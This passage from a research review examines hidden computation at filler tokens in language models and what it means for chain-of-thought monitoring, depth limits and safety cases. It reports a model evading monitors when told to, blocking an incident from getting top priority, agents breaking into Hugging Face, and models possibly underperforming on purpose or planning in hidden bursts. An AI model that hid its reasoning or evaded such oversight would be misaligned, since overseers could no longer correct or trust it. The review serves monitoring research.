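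Jang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put 16 spaces before "Answer:" in a prompt asking Gemma-3-4B about the creatine kinase reaction. Some of the spaces attended strongly to the word "kinase", and in layer 23 of 34 they attended strongly to option D, the correct answer. This is weak evidence, because the example is one where filler had corrected the model's answer, and Jang and colleagues did not block the attention to see whether the answer changed.

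### Two atomic numbers and their sum

In one example from Brauer and colleagues, the hidden values are 77 and 35, the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine, and the answer is 112. They gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 additions of this kind, each followed by ten dots, and used the logit lens to read the most likely tokens at every position and layer. They counted how often the most likely number was exactly right. The table gives the best place to read each value in the 244 questions the model answered correctly.

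| Value | Best position | Best layer | Correct readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First atomic number (77) | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number (35) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (112) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two atomic numbers are easiest to read at almost the same depth but at different positions, and their sum appears about eight layers higher. This pattern would be expected from extra width, because the model can do the two lookups in parallel and only the addition depends on their results. The layers are approximate, since a value may be present before the lens can read it.

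When the model got the question right without filler, the correct sum was still easy to read at the answer position. The two atomic numbers were harder to read there and did not appear at separate positions.

When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable at the dots, but the correct sum usually was not. The correct sum was among the two strongest numbers for 22% of the questions answered correctly and 2% of the others. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved both facts and then failed to add them. But the correct sum would also be missing if the model had added them and made a small mistake, so the result shows that the failure came after retrieval but not what it was. The model failed earlier on some questions about capital cities. The city's name was among the two strongest words for 58% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

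### Filler compared with a written derivation

The systems of equations require a longer chain of steps. In one, bec is 50, cad is 2bec − 21, and the model has to find 2cad − 29. The intermediate values are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Brauer and colleagues traced these values through DeepSeek V3 under three conditions, with 500 examples per condition.

With no filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

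The dots therefore seem to spread out the model's ordinary single pass, rather than each handling one step as in a silent version of a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and does not prove that the two algorithms differ. The result is consistent with the limit on serial depth, because the chain still goes up through the layers only once.

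### Moving the dots' states to another question

The hidden steps that Bharadwaj read from a small model might have played no part in its answers. To rule out the same possibility in DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues used *key-value cache transplants*. They ran the model on two questions, a donor and a target, and copied the donor's stored keys and values into the target's run only at the filler positions. They left the target's question unchanged in both the text and the cache.

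The two questions in each pair differed in one hidden value. For example, the donor question could be iridium plus bromine and the target question gold plus bromine. If the dots hold the first atomic number, the transplant should make the answer 112 more likely and 114 less likely.

| Task | Rank of the donor's answer before | Rank after | Model gives the donor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
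| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, first one differs, 50 dots | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, second one differs, 50 dots | 90 | about 32 | 2.8% |

The ranks are out of roughly 129,000 possible tokens. The donor's answer became much more likely in every test, so the dots carry information about the particular question and the model uses it. A constant push like the one Shi and colleagues describe can't explain this, because it would be the same for both questions.

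Complete swaps were rare, partly because the model could still read the target's question directly at the answer position. Mixing two computations can also produce an answer that is right for neither question. On the equations, the transplant changed 35% of the answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. On questions with one fact and a number, the swap rate rose to 22% when the model had got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

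A more precise test transplanted only some of the filler positions and showed that those where an atomic number was readable with the logit lens accounted for most of the effect. With 50 dots, the filler region has 53 positions, and the first atomic number was readable at 12 of them in at least 15% of examples. Transplanting those 12 produced 93% of the full shift in rank. Transplanting the other 41 moved the donor's answer by only 12 places and never produced a swap. For the second atomic number, transplanting the 16 positions where it was readable produced 85% of the full shift.

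### Reading hidden steps without knowing them in advance

To find 77 at a dot with the methods above, researchers need to know that they are looking for 77. An auditor would not know this, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that needs no correct answers and no training:

1. Run the model and save its internal state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to layers 30 to 60, where it is more reliable. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all the examples at that layer and position. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
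3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One of these lists starts with the Chinese word for boron and the token "Neptune", and it also includes "93", "5" and "Np". Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. The eighth token is "Californ", the beginning of californium, which is element 98, and 98 is the sum of 5 and 93.

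The table shows how often the hidden value was among the two strongest tokens of the relevant kind, and how often it was among the first two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the sum of two atomic numbers, both numbers had to appear. The figures cover questions the model answered correctly.

| Task | Model | No judge | With judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
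| Sum of two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The recovery rate of 82–94% depends on a capable judge. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, recovery on DeepSeek's two-number sums was only 51%. The judge's instructions also help somewhat, since they refer to a calculation and require exactly two numbers.

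Several controls test whether the judge could be guessing. When it received the list from a different question, it found the right values about 1% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues kept only the numbers in the lists for two-number sums, its accuracy fell to 36% on DeepSeek and 73% on Kimi, about the same as with no judge. When they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39% on DeepSeek and 28% on Kimi.

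They conclude that the judge chooses among values already in the list, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judge still found both numbers in 39% of the DeepSeek lists after those numbers had been removed. It probably recalled them from the names of the elements in the lists. Since the question also names the elements, a judge that works this way recovers information already in the question, not a hidden step. For this task, the figures without a judge are a safer measure.

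The other tasks avoid this problem. In the letter task, the question describes a city or element without naming it, so the name is a real intermediate result. The equations use meaningless variable names that give the judge no clues, and the judge added almost nothing on that task. The equations also provide good evidence that the dots hold more than a copy of the prompt. The value the model had to compute for the queried variable was among the two strongest numbers in 82% of cases, while the prompt number it was computed from was among them in only 2%.

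When the procedure missed, it usually found something else from the same calculation. On the equations, when the strongest number was not the queried variable's value, it was the next step in the chain 67% of the time and unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time.

Most of this work used copies of the models compressed to 4-bit weights, but a check on DeepSeek's original 8-bit version gave similar results. The *Jacobian lens*, a newer tool that accounts for how later layers usually transform a state, picked out the same best position and layer for both atomic numbers and the sum. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning doesn't seem to hide the values. In Kimi K2.5, which had such training, the two atomic numbers were the two strongest numbers in 81% of cases.

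### A different result in Qwen3-235B

The evidence from Qwen3-235B is harder to interpret. Baherwani and colleagues examined the model's internal states as it counted the variables in short code snippets. They compared filler that listed animals, which helped the model a lot, with filler that listed the Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little.

The order of the filler mattered. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. If every extra token simply gave the model the same amount of computation, the order should not matter.

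They then used *activation patching*, which replaces internal states in one run with states from another. During a run with Fibonacci numbers, they inserted the states from the animal filler at one layer, across all the filler positions, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals}-\text{Fibonacci}}$$

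| Patched layer | Difference recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. The high recovery at layer 0 is weak evidence for this, because the states there contain little beyond the tokens themselves. Replacing them is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt, which should recover nearly everything. The decline at higher layers is more informative. A patch at layer 70 can affect the answer only through what later positions read from the filler above that layer, and patching there no longer helps. Later positions therefore seem to read most of what the answer depends on from the filler between about layers 30 and 70.

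These patches compare two kinds of filler, while the transplants in DeepSeek V3 compared two questions, so the patches don't show whether the useful part of the states depends on the code the model is analyzing.

A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads internal states, comes closer to testing this. Baherwani and colleagues trained one to predict the correct number of variables from the average state across the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals as filler, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler, compared with 20% for guessing. The states from the animal filler contain more information about the answer, but the model may not use it. The scores are all multiples of 1/150, so the test set probably had about 150 problems, and differences of a few points mean little.

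The most important result comes from the multiplication task, where Baherwani and colleagues changed the attention mask so that the filler, a row of counting numbers, could not attend to anything before it. With no solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with masked filler. In a second test, the corresponding scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. The two scores without filler should have been about equal, so something else in the set-up probably differed, but masked filler improved accuracy in both tests.

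Under this mask, the states at the filler tokens are the same for every question, so they can't hold a partial product of the two numbers. They can still affect the answer because the answer position attends to them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from redistributed attention or shifted positions.

They also blocked smaller parts of the prompt one at a time, which changed accuracy by less than three points. Scores for the same unmasked filler varied by up to 3.6 points between these tests, so the small differences are weak evidence of which connections matter.

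### Shifted activations

Shi and colleagues propose that slashes help by adding a nearly constant vector, which moves values in the first feedforward network away from zero. In their account, the slashes hold no information about the question. To produce this shift without slashes, they moved some of the values near zero further out, each by a random amount, and kept their signs.

| Model and test | No change | Slashes | Direct shift |
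| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The direct shift produced similarly small gains. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem on average. Unmodified Llama scores 43.0% on MATH-500 here but 41.8% and 35.4% elsewhere in the paper, a much larger difference than any of the gains. The direct shift also has two settings that need tuning, and only some combinations help. Shi and colleagues explored these settings on MATH-500 itself, which may have inflated the results on that test.

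Other results fit the theory less well. Slashes between the system prompt and the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 to 75.0%, but slashes at the start of the prompt lowered it to 69.6%, even though the question's tokens can attend to them there too. Rows of question marks also lowered the score to 69.6%, though they too should add a nearly constant vector. Repeating the word "he" 55 times helped, but adding unrelated sentences did not. Shi and colleagues explain that varied words push the states in many directions. If so, the varied word lists that helped Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.5 must work in some other way.

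Slashes at the end of the input reduced the score to zero, because the model just repeated them. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about filler that comes after a question. Shi and colleagues also state that their analysis does not cover what happens at the meaningless tokens.

### Which gains come from work on the question

Causal attention rules out part of Shi and colleagues' explanation for filler placed after a question. Such filler can change the states only at later positions, such as the "Answer:" label, and not those at the question's digits and operators. Filler in the solved examples could still affect the question, since the examples come first, but Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question.

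The strongest evidence for problem-specific computation comes from DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations. Filler nearly doubled its accuracy, a gain of 30 points. The dots held values that the model had to compute, and changing their states changed many answers. It is still unclear how much of the gain this computation explains. A direct test would use the mask applied to Qwen3-235B to stop the dots from attending to the equations, then measure how much of the gain remained. For the sum of two atomic numbers, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy by only three points, so the detailed analysis of that task shows more about how the model uses the dots than about why they help.

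Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication without examples persisted when the filler tokens could not attend to the question, so it does not come from processing the question at those tokens. The gains from Shi and colleagues' slashes do not come from such processing either. Qwen3-235B's gain on counting variables could come from it or from something else.

For closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5, the main evidence for computation on the problem at filler tokens is that filler helped much more after the question than before it. But placement alone does not prove this, because filler placed after the question also helped Qwen3-235B when masking kept the filler tokens from attending to the question. Claude's gains are larger and more consistent than Qwen's and may well come from the kind of computation found in DeepSeek V3, but testing this requires access to Claude's internal states.

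## What computation outside the text means for monitoring

An overseer who reads only the text can't see the values DeepSeek V3 computes at a row of dots. How much this matters depends on how far a model can plan without writing anything. Researchers have tried to estimate that from a model's design and test scores.

### When written reasoning gives a plan away

The necessity argument is that a model has to write out part of a harmful plan if the plan takes more sequential steps than the model's layers allow. A monitor can then spot the plan, provided the words mean what they appear to mean. Filler tokens don't raise the limit on sequential steps, but they can help a model do more computation within it.

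On this basis, Schulz (2025) proposes a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. A developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't use its CoT, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability the CoT makes possible. Nobody needs to know how many steps a harmful plan takes, because the developer tests the model directly.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, partly support the necessity argument. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did not seem able to hide its reasoning on tasks that required reasoning. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that Astra can complete without a CoT, as the argument predicts.

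The same tests are less reassuring about whether the written reasoning can be trusted. OpenAI measured how often models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Harm that needs few steps

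Some harmful choices may take no more steps than the harmless alternative. For example, a model may need little more computation to deliberately give a wrong answer on a test than to answer correctly. Studies from 2026 show that latent computation can affect a model's output without appearing in its written reasoning.

OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol even when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty, and the difference mostly disappeared when the chains were equally long. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to be less inclined to put its reasoning into words and to have less need to do so. Longer chains did not solve the problem on one set of health questions, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that appeared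 independent of the change.

A model also may not need to work out a whole plan at once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, draws this lesson from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its author had expected subverting oversight to take a lot of hidden reasoning, but now thinks a model might need only enough to gain more time to think unobserved.

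A commenter on another post about Astra worries that a model could plan in short hidden bursts and repeat them throughout a long task. The layer limit still applies across those bursts, so a conclusion from the top layer can shape later planning only through something the model writes, such as a line of reasoning, a command or a file. Monitors that also see the model's actions therefore have a better chance of catching such planning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, they did much better than monitors that read only the CoT. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that saw everything and was set to raise the alarm readily, but it sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from giving an incident top priority.

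### How much depth is too much

The necessity argument also depends on a limit that developers can raise by adding layers or choosing a design that reuses them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which models with about 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without a CoT. The experiments had several confounders, so the figure is uncertain.

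Complexity theory gives some reason to think that planning needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of making successive choices under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, reasonably sized circuits whose depth grows only as log n can't solve the general planning problem for these processes. But this result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, and a particular harmful plan could be short.

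The forum post quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit complexity about this question. They have so far agreed that a depth limit provides significant protection only if it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds (the post takes him to mean layers) a fake bound. If he is right, even ordinary transformers may be close to the depth at which the argument stops helping.

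### Opaque serial depth

To make such comparisons precise, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation that passes through nothing a person can read. They treat a model's whole response as one large circuit in which each output token feeds into the passes that follow. Some nodes in this circuit are marked as interpretable, usually the input and output tokens. If $f_u$ is the function that computes interpretable node u from other interpretable nodes, the opaque serial depth is

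$$\max_u\;\min_{C\text{ computes }f_u}\text{depth}(C)$$

C can be any circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. Without the size limit, a table of every possible answer would make any computation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network's structure. Adding n numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ levels, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Their small example has one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer takes two levels, one to multiply by a weight and one to apply the activation function. The second takes four because it also has to add four numbers,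 and the output takes three, for a total of nine.

Sheffield and colleagues apply nearly the same method to Gemma3-1B, a transformer with 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. One of these layers breaks down as follows:

| Operation | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Compute queries, keys and values from a vector of 1,152 numbers | 10 |
| Compare queries with keys | 9 |
| Rescale the matches and apply the exponential | 2 |
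| Add up the values from 512 tokens and divide | 11 |
| Combine the attention heads | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the residual stream | 3 |
| Feedforward network | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

The other four layers attend to all 32,768 tokens, which takes 79 levels each. The 26 layers therefore have a depth of at most 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 = 1,922, before counting anything outside them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 for the same model, mainly because they allow only simpler gates and use fewer shortcuts. These are their bounds for the whole Gemma 3 family at maximum context length:

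| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does the calculation in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

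They used the program on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its feedforward networks. The model had 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same method. They conclude that this type of design probably reduces depth, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers, since their model had only 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

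Filler hardly changes these figures. For the 27B model, the bound is $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$, where T is the number of tokens. Adding 300 dots to a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises the bound by about 8, from roughly 11,520. The loss mask doesn't change the bound, because depth depends on the architecture and not on the trained weights. Any gain from filler therefore comes from better use of nearly the same depth, which this measure can't detect.

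Design changes make much more difference. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the vector length and C is the number of continuous thoughts.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous thoughts | C × L(log T + log D) |
| Stored internal vectors that the model can reread and update | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

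The table assumes that nobody can read the continuous thoughts or the stored vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no clean definition. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given node, or considering what training optimised that node to do. Even readable text gives only a snapshot of the computation, so low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that an overseer will understand how the model reached its answer.

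### Redwood Research's version

Redwood Research proposed a more specific standard on its blog a week after Astra's release, and Sheffield and colleagues later published it as a paper. Their measure, *NLS depth*, counts the steps between nodes that are rooted in natural language. A node qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
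- The developer has not added outputs without an established meaning, such as continuous vectors or an invented vocabulary.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

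$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma3-1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,922 from the detailed count. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A model that took 1,000 continuous thoughts would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

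Developers can calculate NLS depth before training a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But it doesn't reflect most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the model's NLS depth would stay the same.

The measure also overstates the depth of some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high only because it contains long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in the definition. They are more concerned about the higher depth of Kimi-K3, because its design is partly recurrent.

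### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The question became public just before Astra's release, when the technology publication The Information reported that the model runs some of its layers several times for each token, a design called a *looped transformer*. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and taking it further.

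Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X on September 2 (date inferred from TNW, 2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The statement rules out a model that runs its layers hundreds of times, but it is hard to convert into a number of serial operations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and different counting methods give very different results. For GPT-3, the forum post cites an estimate of about 400 serial operations, while Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000.

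GPT-4 was also several generations old by then. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

Greenblatt also raised the concern that the number of loops might currently be set low, and that OpenAI might be able to increase it later with little or no retraining. Research on looped models is mixed on whether this would be worthwhile. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, ran up to 64 loops, but the largest looped model in the forum post's survey, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

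Looping may not explain why Astra is harder to monitor. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as extra ordinary layers would. A larger model could also need to write less. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the general decline in monitorability to other causes: models have become much smarter without written reasoning, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they increasingly mix it with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible contributing factor, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

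### How long a task a model can do without writing

Depth limits what a model could do in theory. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, instead estimates *no-CoT time horizons*. The researchers test models without written reasoning on tasks with known human completion times, then fit a curve to the success rates. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

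*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies the same tests to the newer model. The suite has 37 benchmarks, and the main estimate uses the 31 that need only a short answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to show where its ability ends. The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis deals with this:

| Method | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
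| --- | --- | --- |
| Real benchmarks only | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the suite's range |
| Ten hypothetical benchmarks added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and a score of zero | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Benchmarks with near-perfect scores removed | 9 minutes | – |

The post's best guess for Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, which would be a clear acceleration since *Think Fast*. One commenter objected to the invented zeros because Astra might well solve some tasks that take people several hours. They would say only that the horizon, if Astra has a well-defined one, is probably above eight minutes.

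Despite its 20-minute horizon, Astra can't reliably do 20 minutes of work without writing out its reasoning. It succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take about one to two minutes. Its accuracy also varied widely, from 100% on a task that chains up to ten lookups to 31% on sudokus and 15% on KenKen puzzles, which are similar to sudoku but involve arithmetic.

Human time is also a poor measure of sequential steps. A person may spend an hour checking possibilities one by one, while a transformer checks them all at once. The horizons are therefore better evidence of how much a model can accomplish without writing than of how many sequential steps its reasoning takes. How much it can accomplish may matter more for oversight.

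### Monitoring internal states

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra's results that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained on the network's internal states, but gives no results for them.

Simple tools have recovered numbers and names at filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which is the best evidence that hidden computation there could be monitored. No one has tested whether those tools could find a harmful plan.

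Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for monitoring internal states will be ready to replace reading a model's written reasoning soon. They also expect internal states to become harder to interpret in models that do more of their reasoning there, because these models may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. For now, monitoring internal states is more convincing as an addition to reading the written reasoning, and mostly for developers, since outside auditors rarely have the access it requires.

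### Testing with and without filler

The first part of Schulz's safety case requires a test of what a model can do without a CoT. Such a test can underestimate the model if it leaves no tokens between the question and the answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes a quick experiment that added counting numbers after the question, with these changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | No filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
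| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The gain in mathematics is about twice the largest gain Greenblatt found for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, where earlier GPT models had gained nothing. None of the 71,000 samples contained hidden reasoning tokens, so the extra accuracy doesn't seem to come from reasoning the provider hid.

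If evaluators had tried only ten numbers as filler, they would have concluded that filler hurts performance on the scheming questions and barely helps in mathematics. They should test several lengths and treat the best score as the model's ability. This takes little compute because the answers are so short.

Even the best score may understate what a model can do without a CoT. Sheffield and colleagues note that there is no standard way to elicit that ability in full. A model may not try hard, or may deliberately do badly, while heavy fine-tuning for the test could teach it new skills. These results are also weak evidence about dangerous tasks, since most benchmarks tested with filler involve mathematics, facts or puzzles. Nobody seems to have tested whether filler makes a model better at planning how to evade a monitor in a realistic setting.

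### Reporting depth and architecture

Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to track NLS depth and be open about it. For models with secret designs, they suggest reporting it as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both calculated the same way. Pachocki's statement has this form, but the design of its reference model is also secret. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth that a company uses in practice the most important figure. The greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well would also be informative, and would address Greenblatt's worry about a dial.

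They also ask companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might inherit abilities it could not have learned on its own. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Reporting depth would give early warning of a move to continuous thoughts or heavily looped models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to reading the CoT: drift away from legible English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure, and a shift to latent reasoning. A depth figure would reveal only the fourth, and only some forms of it. Sheffield and colleagues show that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, but this doesn't show that it predicts how often monitors fail.

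### Choosing which positions training scores

If leaving positions out of the loss freed them for hidden computation, developers could score more of them as a precaution, for example by training on prompts as well as responses. This would take little extra compute, because the model already makes a prediction at every position.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that scoring more tokens would prevent much hidden computation. Many models benefit from filler tokens even though pretraining scored nearly every token, and small models have learned to compute over dots and zeros that the loss scored. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, scoring an extra token did disrupt hidden computation, but it damaged a general ability to combine facts. Doing this on purpose might therefore make a model worse at ordinary questions too.

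Using loss masks as a safeguard is untested, because none of the experiments on them measured how well a monitor could follow the model. Researchers could test it by training copies of a model with different loss masks and comparing how often a monitor that reads each copy's reasoning misses something important.
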